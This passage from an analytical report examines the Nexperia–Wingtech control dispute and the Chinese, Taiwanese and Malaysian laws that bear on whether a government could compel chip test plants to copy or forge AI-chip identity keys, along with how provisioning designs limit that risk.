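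Nexperia makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester and packages and tests the chips in China, Malaysia and the Philippines. Before the dispute, about 70 per cent of its shipments came from Dongguan, the head of its Chinese unit told the Chinese business news service Yicai (Yicai Global, *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

### How the company split

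In December 2024 the American government put Wingtech on its Entity List of foreign companies subject to export restrictions. On 29 September 2025 it extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by firms on the list, including Nexperia. The next day the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs used an emergency power in the Goods Availability Act to bar Nexperia, for a year, from moving parts of the company, dismissing executives or taking certain other decisions without the ministry's permission. Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025), dated 14 October, gives two reasons for the order: serious management failings under its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, who also controls Wingtech, and the risk that European industry would run short of chips.

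Separately, the Enterprise Chamber of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which handles disputes over how companies are run, suspended Zhang as a director on 7 October after an emergency hearing. It also put nearly all the voting rights attached to Wingtech's shares under an independent administrator. Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle* reports Wingtech's objection that the chamber had already made its first rulings on 1 October, in a single day and without hearing the company.

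China's Ministry of Commerce responded on 4 October by forbidding Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors to export certain finished components. On 18 October, 18 days after the Dutch order, the Chinese unit told its staff in a WeChat post to follow only the domestic company's instructions. Caixin's *Nexperia's China Unit Tells Staff to Ignore Dutch Head Office* (2025) describes the two halves of the company as effectively decoupled from that point.

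On 29 October Nexperia announced that it had stopped supplying wafers directly to Dongguan because the Chinese unit refused to pay for them. In a further *Update on company developments* (2025), dated 14 November, Nexperia wrote that it had kept sending wafers throughout October and estimated that the Chinese unit had enough wafers and finished products to last several months.

The United States then suspended its ownership rule for a year, China began to allow exports by exemption, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. The court's measures remained in force, however, and Wingtech had not regained full control. Some early reports treated the dispute as over, and *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner* (Calatayud and Kirby, 2025) had to be corrected on this point.

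### Authenticity and the company seals

On 5 November 2025 Nexperia published another *Update on company developments* (2025). The company said it could no longer oversee manufacturing in Dongguan, so it could not guarantee the "intellectual property, technology, authenticity and quality standards" of anything the plant had delivered since 13 October. Nexperia doesn't explain in the update why it chose that date, which was nine days after the export ban and five days before the WeChat post.

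A diode has no identity key to check, so its authenticity depends on where it came from and how it was made. Nexperia called the products of its other sites authentic because they used its own wafers, approved materials and standard processes. Its head office had no way to check the Dongguan plant's products, but it did not accuse the plant of selling fakes. The plant was probably still packaging genuine wafers from Europe at the time.

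Nexperia also had a commercial reason to issue the warning, since it was offering customers other ways to get its chips. The warning is therefore weak evidence about the quality of the chips. It is much better evidence that head office could no longer see what was happening in the plant, because the other side agrees. A Yicai Global report based largely on an interview with the head of the Chinese unit also says that head office has no access to the Chinese plants.

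The same statement accuses the Chinese unit of taking its companies' official seals "without legitimate cause or explanation", opening unauthorised bank accounts and sending customers letters with false information. In China, whoever holds a company's seal can usually sign contracts and deal with banks in the company's name. The accusation comes from one party to the dispute, and whether the managers misused the seals depends partly on whose authority over the Chinese companies one accepts.

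The seals are the closest parallel in this case to a chip identity. An outsider who receives a sealed letter can check that the seal is genuine, but not that the person who used it was authorized to do so. Similarly, a remote computer can check a certificate, but not whether it was issued honestly. From Nijmegen, Nexperia could do little about the seals except ask customers to verify any message they received.

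### The Chinese side's account

Wingtech and the Chinese unit blame the Dutch for nearly all of this. In their view, the Dutch authorities took the company from its lawful investor, and head office then cut off plants that were trying to serve their customers. Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reports Wingtech's claims that it has put the stability of Nexperia's operations and deliveries first and shown the utmost restraint. China's Ministry of Commerce also holds the Dutch side responsible for the shortages and calls the court's "wrongful ruling" a key obstacle to a settlement, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper, but it reports Wingtech's position in detail.

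Parts of this account are well supported. Head office did stop the wafers, and it also cut the Chinese staff off from its computer systems. Caixin's *Nexperia Disables China Staff Accounts as Control Dispute Escalates* (2026) describes a letter in which the Chinese unit told customers that head office had disabled the accounts of every employee in China at 7:02 p.m. on 3 March 2026. Staff lost access to Office 365 and SAP, which many manufacturers use to keep order and stock records, and some production stopped for a time. If the plant had still been recording its work in SAP, the cutoff would also have deprived head office of one of its last sources of information about the plant.

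Accounts differ on whether head office had stopped paying Chinese staff, which the Chinese unit's defenders give as its reason for breaking away. Caixin's machine-written timeline repeats the claim as a report, while the timeline with its earlier article cites an employee whose salary arrived on time.

Wingtech calls its treatment "expropriation", a description the Dutch court rejects. In February 2026 the court ordered a full investigation of Nexperia. Rechtspraak's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares still belong to Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding and that their transfer to an administrator is temporary. The court found that Nexperia had handled a conflict of interest carelessly. It also saw signs that Zhang, facing the threat of sanctions, had changed the company's strategy without consulting colleagues and had restricted the powers of European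 managers. These are grounds for an investigation, not yet a finding of mismanagement. Wingtech's sense of having lost the company is still easy to understand, because the temporary measures have lasted more than a year and Yicai Global reports that Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

### Two supply chains

The Chinese unit began looking for other wafer suppliers in the last quarter of 2025 rather than wait for head office to resume shipments. By the end of March 2026 it was working with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers. Each yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an eight-inch wafer, and the unit's head told Yicai Global that this had let it cut some prices. It is less clear how far the work has got. The Yicai article describes risk production, an early stage of manufacturing, in July and August, while *Nexperia China bounces back with global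 launch after Dutch wafer ban* (Zhang, 2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reports the unit's claim to have reached mass production in under 11 months.

The Wuxi plant has begun trial production of models that Nexperia normally packages in Malaysia and the Philippines. The unit's head expected all three of its main product lines to have a wholly Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines and hiring outside manufacturers.

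The doubt over authenticity is therefore more serious than in November 2025, when customers could not be sure that the Dongguan plant had followed Nexperia's procedures. A customer who buys a new part from Nexperia China today may get a chip from a wafer that no Nexperia factory made, tested at a plant that Nexperia cannot enter.

### The lawsuits of 2026

In May 2026, Wingtech sued Nexperia, its equipment-making affiliate ITEC and three Nexperia executives in Dongguan, demanding 8 billion yuan (US$1.2 billion) in damages and the return of its control over Nexperia. Nexperia (2026) replied that it had gone to the Dutch court only to stop severe mismanagement, and repeated its complaints about the seals and bank accounts. On 28 August, the Dongguan court froze Nexperia's stakes in four Chinese subsidiaries and ITEC's stake in a fifth, worth about 2.14 billion yuan in total. Evertiq's *Chinese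 court freezes Nexperia assets worth €270 million* (2026) reports that the freeze lasts until August 2029. Nexperia still legally owns the plant but cannot run it or easily sell it.

In an order dated 2 November, a Dongguan court barred six parties from selling shares in Nexperia or disposing of certain intellectual property. Two days later, news emerged that Nexperia was suing Wingtech and three others in Amsterdam for US$2 billion. Nexperia alleges that they built a competing supply chain in China and disrupted its business (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*).

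On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan and not to use the order of 2 November to stop Nexperia from selling assets. In one claim, Wingtech demanded all of Nexperia's shares free of charge unless the Dutch investigation ended. Wingtech faces fines of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that the court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now looking for possible investors. Wingtech says these officials proposed a "Two Circles" plan, under which it would keep the Chinese companies and outsiders would take control of the rest. The officials accuse Wingtech of misrepresenting confidential talks and deny that they are currently seeking to divide the company. Wingtech intends to appeal and maintains that the Dutch ruling has no effect in China.

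Nexperia cannot get financial data from its Chinese subsidiaries, so it is unlikely to get test records from their plants either. In October 2026 it complained that its requests for the data had received no substantive response, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). It published its 2025 results almost eleven months after the year ended, and removed five Chinese subsidiaries from the accounts from 1 October 2025 because it had lost actual control of them. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) puts the one-off losses for the year at more than half of Nexperia's annual revenue.

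### The economic security laws

In this dispute, Wingtech relies on Chinese laws that punish companies for carrying out foreign sanctions or for breaking off business with China. The main one is the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, and the State Council, China's cabinet, added Decrees 834 and 835 in spring 2026. China's intelligence laws play no visible part in the dispute.

| Law | What sets it off | What can follow |
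|---|---|---|
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (2021) | Someone carries out, or helps to carry out, a foreign state's discriminatory measures against Chinese citizens or companies | The injured party can sue; the state can take countermeasures, which everyone in China must apply |
| Decree 834, on supply chains (2026) | A foreign company breaks off normal dealings with Chinese partners, discriminates against them or endangers China's supply chains | Officials can question people and copy documents; the state can ban trade, investment and dealings with the company and with firms it controls |
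| Decree 835, on foreign jurisdiction (2026) | The Ministry of Justice finds that another state's measure reaches improperly beyond its borders | Nobody may carry out the measure, though Chinese parties can apply for a waiver; penalties include fines and asset freezes, and the injured party can sue |

Wingtech's lawsuit rests on the oldest of the three, the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. SCMP's *Wingtech sues Dutch unit Nexperia* reports that the suit accuses Nexperia and its executives of "discriminatory restrictive measures" under that law. The Dongguan court has yet to try the claim. If it succeeds, executives in Nijmegen will owe damages in China for doing what Dutch authorities required of them. Chinese courts have shown some willingness to rule this way. Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* describes a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered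 more than 80 million yuan from a foreign firm that had suspended payments because of a third country's sanctions.

Article 15 of Decree 834 is the most relevant provision for a chip designer thinking of leaving a Chinese test house. The law firm Zhong Lun warns that if a multinational in a critical sector moves a production line from China to Southeast Asia, officials might treat this as interrupting normal transactions and blacklist the parent company. The warning is notable because Zhong Lun reassured foreign governments about Huawei, although firms that sell compliance advice have a reason to stress risks.

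Lawyers read the article differently. White & Case's *China issues new supply chain security regulations* says a company must both depart from normal market principles and cause or threaten material harm. Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) says either discriminating against Chinese partners or harming China's supply chains is grounds for an investigation. A designer that lets its contract with a Suzhou test house expire and hires one in Singapore faces little risk under the first reading. Under the second, harm alone could justify an investigation, which might matter if a very large customer left or several left together.

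The reason a company gives for leaving may matter more than the move itself. Debevoise advises companies not to announce such moves in language that sounds discriminatory. A designer would go against that advice if it said it was leaving because Beijing might order its test house to forge chip identities, so a careful designer would cite costs instead. As a result, public announcements will be an even poorer guide to what designers think of Chinese sites than they were when King Yuan sold its Suzhou plant in 2024.

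In June 2026 the Ministry of Commerce issued a 22-article set of rules for these investigations. Xinhua's *China issues, implements rules for industrial, supply chain security investigations* (2026) presents the rules as a way to keep supply chains stable. *China increases pressure by ramping up sanctions and anti-sanctions toolkit* (2026), from the law firm CMS, says they set out when the ministry may investigate a company for reducing its dependence on China. American agencies have warned that six State Council decrees could hinder companies that want to diversify their supply chains, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Warn Six Chinese Decrees Could Raise Compliance and Supply-Chain Risks* (2026).

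There are few enforcement cases to judge by so far. Linklaters' *China new rules on supply chain security* says that China has enforced both decrees, but its example, a European subsidy investigation, falls under Decree 835. CMS's *State Council Decree 835 countering unlawful extraterritorial jurisdiction measures in practice* counts two findings under that decree, both against European subsidy investigations that sought information held in China. Debevoise notes that China has used its older countermeasures relatively rarely. A penalty for moving a test contract abroad is therefore possible, but it looks unlikely if the move is quiet.

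None of these laws would support the central part of the test demand, which is for 200 extra identities. Article 11 of Decree 834 lets the government organise production in an emergency that threatens a critical sector, and companies must cooperate. But the article covers the supply of goods and does not mention false certificates. Officials investigating under Article 15 can copy relevant documents, which could include a test house's list of chips. For a designer, the laws mainly make leaving more expensive.

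Decrees 834 and 835 could also make a forgery harder to detect. Article 13 of Decree 834 allows action against anyone who breaks Chinese rules when collecting information about supply chains in China. White & Case expects officials to leave legitimate commercial checks alone and concentrate on work they see as harmful to national interests. On that view, a routine quality audit of a test house should be safe, but an audit meant to find out whether the state had tampered with chip identities would be far riskier for the auditors. If a foreign regulator demanded a Chinese plant's provisioning records to check them against a chip registry, the Ministry of Justice could use Decree 835 to forbid the plant to answer.

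### From diodes to AI chips

Nexperia's experience is weak evidence about whether China would order a forgery. The company's parts are simple and have no secret identities to copy, and there is no public record of anyone ordering the Dongguan plant to falsify anything. It is also not a clear case of a host government taking over a plant, because the Dutch government acted first and China's best-documented measure was an open export ban. According to public accounts, Wingtech and the local managers were responsible for the break with head office.

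Wingtech, Nexperia's ultimate owner, also made the break easier by supporting the Dongguan managers who defied headquarters in Nijmegen. Local managers who defied the Taiwanese or American parent of a test house would not have their owner's support, and might find it harder to pay wages or keep customers.

The speed of the break is more relevant to AI chips. Nexperia went from normal operations to being unable to vouch for its main test plant in about two weeks. How much damage a similar break would do to an AI chip designer depends largely on its provisioning scheme. If a separate facility abroad signed the certificates, the designer could stop signing on the day it lost contact, leaving the plant with chips that had no valid certificates. If a locked machine on the factory floor signed them, the local managers would still have the machine, and the designer would have to hope that the lock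 held or that it could disable the machine remotely. If the plant had been loading secrets into the chips from outside and had kept copies, the identities of even chips shipped months earlier would be in doubt.

When a plant openly breaks with head office, the chip designer knows when to stop trusting its output. Nexperia could warn customers about anything delivered since 13 October, and an AI chip designer could revoke every certificate issued after such a date. If the plant were acting under a secret government order, the designer would have no such date, because the plant would keep answering head office's emails and sending its usual reports.

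## Taiwanese law and the plants that make most AI chips

Taiwan's government would find it much harder than China's to give a chip plant a secret order of that kind. The five statutes officials would most likely use do not require private manufacturers to help the intelligence services. The strongest powers over factories apply only after the president publicly declares an emergency. This is reassuring, since Taiwan's plants make most of the world's leading AI chips. The greater worry is that another government might one day control the island and any secrets still kept at the plants.

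### What happens in Taiwan

TSMC, the world's largest foundry, makes the wafers for the leading AI chips of Nvidia and AMD, most of them in Taiwan. Taipei Times' *NSTC lists 22 technologies key to security* described TSMC as a key supplier to Nvidia in 2023. TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging in Taiwan, which mounts a processor and its memory on a shared base. ASE and its subsidiary SPIL do some of the packaging and testing, and King Yuan tests finished Nvidia chips.

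A chip can therefore go from blank wafer to finished product under a single government. OpenTitan's assumption that the foundry and test house do not collude is weakest in that case.

Some of the work is moving out of Taiwan. In April 2025 Nvidia announced that TSMC had begun making its Blackwell chips in Arizona, and that SPIL and the American firm Amkor would package and test chips there. King Yuan has its new plant in Singapore. But if chips receive their identities at final test, as in Caliptra's worked example, chips made in Arizona and sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing still get their identities in Taiwan.

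### Intelligence and surveillance

Taiwan's closest counterpart to China's Intelligence Law is the National Intelligence Services Act of 2005. The act's 2020 revision defines intelligence work as collecting, analysing and using information that could affect national security or interests, along with countering foreign spies. It defines information to include records on paper, disks and integrated circuits, so a key fused into a chip would probably count.

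The agencies could therefore take an interest in identity keys, but the act gives them little power to make a company hand any over. It defines helpers as people an agency has selected and approved, who know the nature of the work and accept the agency's direction. This seems to describe informants or recruited specialists, whereas China's Article 7 applies to every organisation and citizen.

The rules that implement Article 13 explicitly require the ministries that normally issue identity documents to provide them for intelligence purposes. The interior ministry handles the identity papers that agents and helpers need for their work, the foreign ministry makes their passports, and the defence ministry supplies military discharge papers and service records. The rules don't extend this duty to test houses that issue certificates for chips.

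Telecoms companies are the main exception. An amendment to the same rules directs the communications regulator to require them, when necessary, to help collect intercepted communications. It also directs the regulator to help the agencies obtain a suspected spy's records. Chou Chih-ping, a legal scholar who reviewed the act in *國家情報工作法立法特色及修法之評析*, calls it patchwork legislation and considers the effort to give covert collection a legal basis unfinished. Such gaps leave room for argument about what agents may do themselves, but they provide little basis for ordering a manufacturer to act.

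A separate statute, the Communication Security and Surveillance Act, governs interception. It limits surveillance to what national security and social order require, according to an official translation in the Laws & Regulations Database of The Republic of China (2018). Article 5 allows a warrant when sufficient evidence ties a suspect to a listed serious crime. Under the Ministry of Justice's English text, targets can include people who provide a suspect with communications equipment or facilities. A test house could conceivably become a target this way, but officials would be intercepting its communications, not giving it orders. They would obtain identity keys only if the plant sent the keys over a network in readable form.

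The duty to help with interception applies to telecoms and postal operators. In national security cases, the head of the National Security Bureau can approve intercepting the communications of foreign and hostile forces. If the target has a registered household in Taiwan, a High Court judge must consent first, or within 48 hours afterward in urgent cases.

The legislature widened the act in July 2024 as part of a package against fraud. The Ministry of Justice's *The Communication Security and Surveillance Act* (2024) lists nine amended articles and one added article. Prosecutors can now ask a court for a warrant for network traffic records, which include "telecom device identification data", the Taipei Times reported. The phrase refers to records of who used a network and with what device, so it is less relevant to chip identities than it sounds.

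Taiwanese authorities have not always followed the statute. The Global Taiwan Institute, a Washington think tank, quotes a researcher named Ho, who found that most authorities "simply skipped the legal procedures" and wrote to operators to ask for what they wanted. This is weak evidence about chip plants because it concerns operators and their customers' data, but it shows that Taiwanese companies have sometimes handed over information in response to an official's letter. A plant that holds copies of identity keys should probably not rely on the warrant requirement alone.

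### The cyber security law

The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Cyber Security Management Act* (2025), revised in September 2025, has more to do with how a plant runs its computers, but it doesn't cover every plant. Among private companies, it places duties mainly on providers of critical infrastructure. A ministry designates each provider, the cabinet approves the choice, and the company receives written notice. Taiwan counts high-tech parks as a critical infrastructure sector, so a large chip plant could be designated.

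A designated company must appoint a security chief, keep a security plan, report incidents and accept audits. After a major incident, officials can summon people for statements, demand reports from independent investigators and inspect the premises. They can also question contractors, but only if their work on the affected systems is connected with the incident. Investigators must show identification, and the company may turn them away if they don't.

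Officials could use these powers to enter a test floor, but the powers are meant for investigating incidents. The act defines cyber security as preventing, among other things, the unauthorised disclosure or alteration of information, so an order to copy keys and falsify a chip list would conflict with its purpose. The fine for obstructing an investigation is at most NT$1 million (roughly US$30,000). The fine for failing to report an incident can be ten times as much, so a company has more reason to report one than to hide it.

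### Peacetime and mobilisation

Taiwan would mobilize its economy for war under the All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act. Article 2, as quoted in a briefing by the All-Out Defense Mobilization Agency, divides mobilization into a peacetime preparation stage and an implementation stage. The implementation stage begins when the president issues an emergency decree under the constitution in response to war, imminent war or another urgent danger to the country.

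The decree can temporarily replace or change ordinary law, but the briefing lists strict conditions. The country must face an urgent danger or a grave economic upheaval, existing law must be inadequate, and there must be no time to legislate in the normal way. The emergency must also be limited in time or place. According to a second briefing by the agency, the cabinet must discuss the decree and the president must submit it to the legislature within ten days. If the legislature refuses to ratify it, the decree lapses at once.

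In wartime, the state could make significant demands on manufacturers. The Ministry of National Defense's *Military Mobilization* describes plans to mobilise civilian factories for expanded production and emergency repairs, and the military rehearses them in exercises. A government at war might well want a foreign designer's AI chips for its own forces, but if it could take genuine chips from the warehouse, it would have little need to forge their identities.

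The legal basis has gaps even for wartime. 許, writing in a journal for Taiwan's reserve forces, complained that the act mostly regulates preparation and sets no clear penalties for people who disobey once mobilisation begins. When the defence ministry proposed amendments in 2023, it said that the act lacked a legal basis for wartime expropriation, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The Taipei Times reported a few days later that opposition politicians and media had attacked the proposals as a possible "return to martial law". Taiwan was under martial law until 1987, and any government that asked for broad powers over private companies would have to contend with public memory of it.

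In peacetime, the state can requisition property and labour only for exercises. The property rules cover machinery, warehouses and research premises, and the labour rules cover science and technology staff, among others. In principle, an official could borrow part of a test plant and its engineers. However, the cabinet's mobilisation council must approve the plan, and the body running the exercise must issue the requisition papers for property at least 20 days ahead, with copies to other offices. These requirements would make a forgery hard to hide.

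### The test demand in Taiwan

Officials who brought the test demand to King Yuan or ASE would have this to work with:

| Law | What a private chip plant must do | Nearest approach to the test demand |
|---|---|---|
| National Intelligence Services Act | Nothing, unless an agency recruits its staff as helpers | Voluntary help |
| Communication Security and Surveillance Act | Nothing, unless it is also a telecoms operator | Interception of the plant's communications |
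| Cyber Security Management Act | Security plans, incident reports and audits, if designated | Inspection after a major incident |
| All-Out Defense Mobilization Readiness Act | Lend property and staff for exercises; expand production in wartime | Use of the site or its workers |
| National Security Act | Refrain from taking listed technology secrets for outsiders | None |

Ordinary criminal procedure is a better way for the government to get copies of any secrets the site holds. A prosecutor investigating a real crime can ask a judge for a warrant to search for and seize evidence, which could include a file of keys. But the prosecutor would have to name a suspected offence, so the government's wish to clone chips would not be sufficient grounds.

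None of the five statutes supports the second part, the 200 extra identities. Taiwan's Criminal Code punishes knowingly false entries in business documents, including electronic records, with up to three years in prison if they could harm the public or another person. A manager who added 200 nonexistent chips to a signed list might well be committing this crime, and no clause in the table would excuse it. An emergency decree could in theory change that, but the government would have to explain to the legislature why the country's survival depended on false certificates.

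The third part, secrecy, is less clear. Officials could classify the demand as a state secret. Article 2 of the National Security Act forbids passing official secrets to a foreign state, to China or to organisations they control. A private American chip designer is none of these, so disclosing the demand to one would not obviously break Article 2, although the general offences of leaking state secrets might still apply. A cautious manager would want legal advice before telling the designer.

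A plant that refused an official order to forge certificates could challenge it in Taiwan's administrative courts and ask a judge to suspend it in the meantime. Article 23 of the constitution allows the state to restrict rights only by law, and only where necessary for purposes such as averting an imminent crisis or maintaining social order. An unwritten duty to forge certificates would probably fail the requirement that restrictions be made by law. The Constitutional Court is a less dependable safeguard than it used to be. For most of 2025 it could hardly function, because the legislature had required more justices to hear a case than were in office.

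The government could also apply pressure without using legal powers. It owns about 6 per cent of TSMC through a state fund and has a seat on the board. But it has an unusually strong reason to hold back, because Taiwan's economy and security both depend heavily on foreign designers trusting its plants with their most valuable products.

### Protecting secrets from outsiders

The National Security Act is the statute most closely tied to the chip industry, but it addresses a different danger, economic espionage. The legislature made this an offence when it amended the act in 2022. *Announcement of National Core Key Technologies*, by the Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li, quotes Article 3, which forbids anyone to obtain trade secrets in national core key technologies by theft, fraud or other improper methods on behalf of a foreign country, mainland China or bodies they control. It is also an offence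 to copy or disclose such a secret without authority, or to keep it after the owner has asked for it to be deleted.

Offenders face five to twelve years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022). Attempts are also punishable, according to the legal publisher Chambers' *Investing In... 2026* (2026). A separate paragraph of the law covers anyone who intends to use the secrets abroad, whoever they work for. The offences took effect only in December 2023, when the government published its first list of 22 technologies, the Taipei Times reported. The list includes chipmaking processes of 14 nanometres and finer, and an advanced form of packaging. In November 2024 the science council said it would add AI chip design and nine other items, the Taipei Times reported.

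The law does not clearly cover identity keys, because it protects knowledge of how to make something, and a key is a random number that contains no information about how to build a chip. The procedures and software for provisioning keys look more like a protected technology, particularly if AI chip design is on the list. Someone who stole only the keys might instead be prosecuted under ordinary trade secret and computer crime laws. Since the offences concern foreign beneficiaries or use abroad, they would not directly stop Taiwan's own agencies from collecting keys for use at home.

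### The prosecutions over TSMC's secrets

The authorities enforce the law, as a case about TSMC's 2-nanometre process showed in 2026. The Hong Kong China News Agency's *台積電洩密案 兩前工程師各判10年、6年徒刑* (2026) describes how a former TSMC engineer joined the Taiwanese arm of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of chip equipment, and wanted to win it more of TSMC's business. From August 2023 he repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC to open internal files on their work laptops, and photographed the screens with his phone. Between May 2024 and June 2025 another engineer, who had no access to the database, logged in with an unsuspecting colleague's password, photographed more material and sent the photographs to the former engineer.

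Prosecutors charged the two main defendants under the National Security Act, among other laws. On 27 April 2026 the Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced the former engineer to ten years in prison and the defendant who had borrowed the password to six. The two who had opened files on their laptops received sentences of three and two years and did not appeal. The Supreme Court rejected the main defendants' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026). A Tokyo Electron employee who admitted destroying evidence received a suspended ten-month sentence, according to 謝's *台積電洩密案 2前工程師各判10年、6年定讞* (2026).

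The copying went on for nearly two years at a company famous for its secrecy, and required little more than a phone and a password. Identity keys could leak in the same way if a plant stored them where staff could display them. If a screen showed 50 keys at a time, 200 photographs would capture the keys for all 10,000 chips in the test demand. A plant avoids this problem if it never holds the keys, or holds them only in a locked machine that won't display them.

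A second case involves China more directly. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reported that on 20 July 2026 prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees for allegedly stealing confidential technology to transfer it to China. The case grew out of an investigation of an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reported that one defendant, a former deputy manager, is accused of copying 21 confidential documents. The allegations concern manufacturing secrets, not identity keys.

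In March 2026 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that the justice ministry wanted stronger powers. A draft would increase penalties for offences committed for China and clarify the liability of intermediaries. The ministry complained that having to prove intent made convictions difficult. The ten-year sentence suggests that courts can be severe when the evidence is good, so an engineer approached by a foreign agency has a strong reason to refuse. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen if a Taiwanese official made the request, because the convicted engineers had acted against the state's interests.

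### Scenario: a blockade or occupation

All these protections assume that Taiwan's present institutions stay in charge, and the government plans for the possibility that they might not. The All-Out Defense Mobilization Agency's *116-117 年度全民防衛動員準備綱領*, its guidelines for 2027 and 2028, describes growing Chinese military pressure, including incursions by aircraft and ships, cyberattacks and propaganda. A chip's identity has to last as long as the chip, so a designer has reason to think several years ahead, even though this pressure doesn't mean that a blockade or invasion is coming.

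In a blockade, the same managers would run the plants under the same law. Tested chips would pile up in warehouses, and damage to undersea cables might cut a plant off from its customers. A plant that relied on a facility abroad for certificates could issue no new identities until the connection returned. A plant with its own signing machine could keep issuing them, and the designer would find out later what it had signed. If the managers were honest, this would be less alarming than the break at Nexperia.

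An occupation would be far worse, because the new authorities would control the buildings, the machines and many of the people who know how they work. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so it would presumably apply the Intelligence Law there, and every engineer on the island would then have a duty to assist. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CNN in 2022 that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with suppliers and customers abroad. He was probably right, but anyone holding the identity keys could still use them to forge chip identities after production stopped.

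The damage to identities issued earlier would depend on what the site had kept. If the chips had generated their own secret keys, the occupiers would find nothing at the site that let them impersonate a chip already in a data centre in Texas. They could try to extract keys from chips left in the warehouse, but would have to attack them one at a time.

If the plant had loaded secrets from outside and kept copies, the occupiers could clone chips that had left Taiwan years before. Revoking every certificate issued after the invasion would not stop these clones, because each clone presents the genuine chip's certificate, which predates the invasion. The designer would have to revoke the older certificates too. For the lot of 10,000 chips, that would cut off all 10,000 chips belonging to honest customers to stop an unknown number of clones. Caliptra lets buyers add fresh randomness on delivery,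 which would protect some of those customers, but only if they had used it.

If a signing machine is captured, the designer could revoke its authority to sign, but this would also invalidate the certificates of genuine chips it had already signed. Dates would be a poor way to separate genuine certificates from forged ones, since whoever controls the machine may also be able to change its clock. Copying a list of every issued certificate abroad each day would solve most of this problem, because the designer could keep accepting the chips on the list and reject all others. The designer could also authorize the machine to sign for only a few days at a time and renew the authorization from abroad, so that a captured machine would soon become useless.

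An invasion would have a public date, as the break at Nexperia did, but designers might still have to look further back than that date. An agency that expected to lose access to Taiwan's plants, or to gain control of them, would have good reason to copy any stored keys before the fighting began.

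## Malaysian law and a Chinese-owned test plant in Penang

Malaysia is an obvious choice for a chip designer that wants its testing done outside China and Taiwan. But some Malaysian test plants have Chinese owners, so a designer that uses one has to consider two governments. The Malaysian government can send police to the plant. The Chinese government can't, but it can pressure the parent company, which chooses the plant's managers.

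### The industry and the plant

Malaysia handles about 13 per cent of the world's chip packaging, assembly and testing, according to Switzerland Global Enterprise's *Malaysia's Semiconductor Industry* (2026). Asia Business Daily's *Malaysia Ranks First in Korean Semiconductor Export Growth* (2025) reports that it is the fifth-largest chip exporter. A national strategy has attracted more than RM63 billion (over US$15 billion) in approved chip investment and aims to double Malaysia's share of the global chip market to 14 per cent by 2029, according to Bernama's *Malaysia Poised To Gain From AI Chip Upcycle*.

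In 2016 AMD sold control of its plants in Suzhou and Penang to Tongfu Microelectronics, which Evertiq's *AMD and Nantong Fujitsu Microelectronics launch JV* calls by its former name. Tongfu still indirectly holds 85 per cent of each plant, according to its annual report (通富微电, *2025 年年度报告*, 2026), and AMD holds the rest. The Malaysian company, TF AMD Microelectronics, announced a second Penang site costing RM2 billion, according to MIDA's *Semiconductor firm TF AMD's RM2b manufacturing plant in Penang to be ready*, and in July 2025 DIGITIMES reported that Tongfu was still expanding its advanced packaging there.

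Tongfu says its Suzhou plant concentrates on the Chinese market and its Penang plant on customers elsewhere. In 2025 both plants worked on packaging and testing for AI and high-performance computing. Penang qualified its packaging for a product that combines several 3-nanometre chips. In October it also began wafer testing and bumping, which adds tiny metal contacts to the wafer. A plant that does both wafer testing and final testing would handle a Caliptra chip when it gets its control passwords and again when it gets its identity.

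None of this shows that the plant gives AI chips their identities. In its annual report, AMD names SPIL, King Yuan and its two joint ventures with Tongfu as the companies that package and test its products, but does not disclose which of them handles its AI accelerators. There seems to be no public account of what provisioning, if any, the Penang plant does, and it may test only processors for servers and personal computers. The legal position would be much the same for other Malaysian plants with Chinese parents. Huatian, another Chinese test house, bought the Malaysian company Unisem in January 2019, according to 华天科技's *2026年半年度报告* (2026).

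### What Malaysian officials can take

Malaysian officials have many ways to get information out of a plant, and in an emergency they can take over the plant itself.

| Power | What officials could obtain | What they need first |
|---|---|---|
| National Security Council Act, section 17 | Information related to national security | A direction from the Council |
| Criminal Procedure Code, sections 116A and 116B | Evidence and computer data, with passwords | A suspected offence; a warrant in less urgent cases |
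| Criminal Procedure Code, section 116C, and Security Offences Act, section 6 | Intercepted communications | A suspected offence and the public prosecutor's approval |
| National Security Council Act, section 30 | Buildings and equipment | A publicly declared security area |
| Cyber Security Act | Incident reports and audits | Designation of the plant as critical infrastructure |

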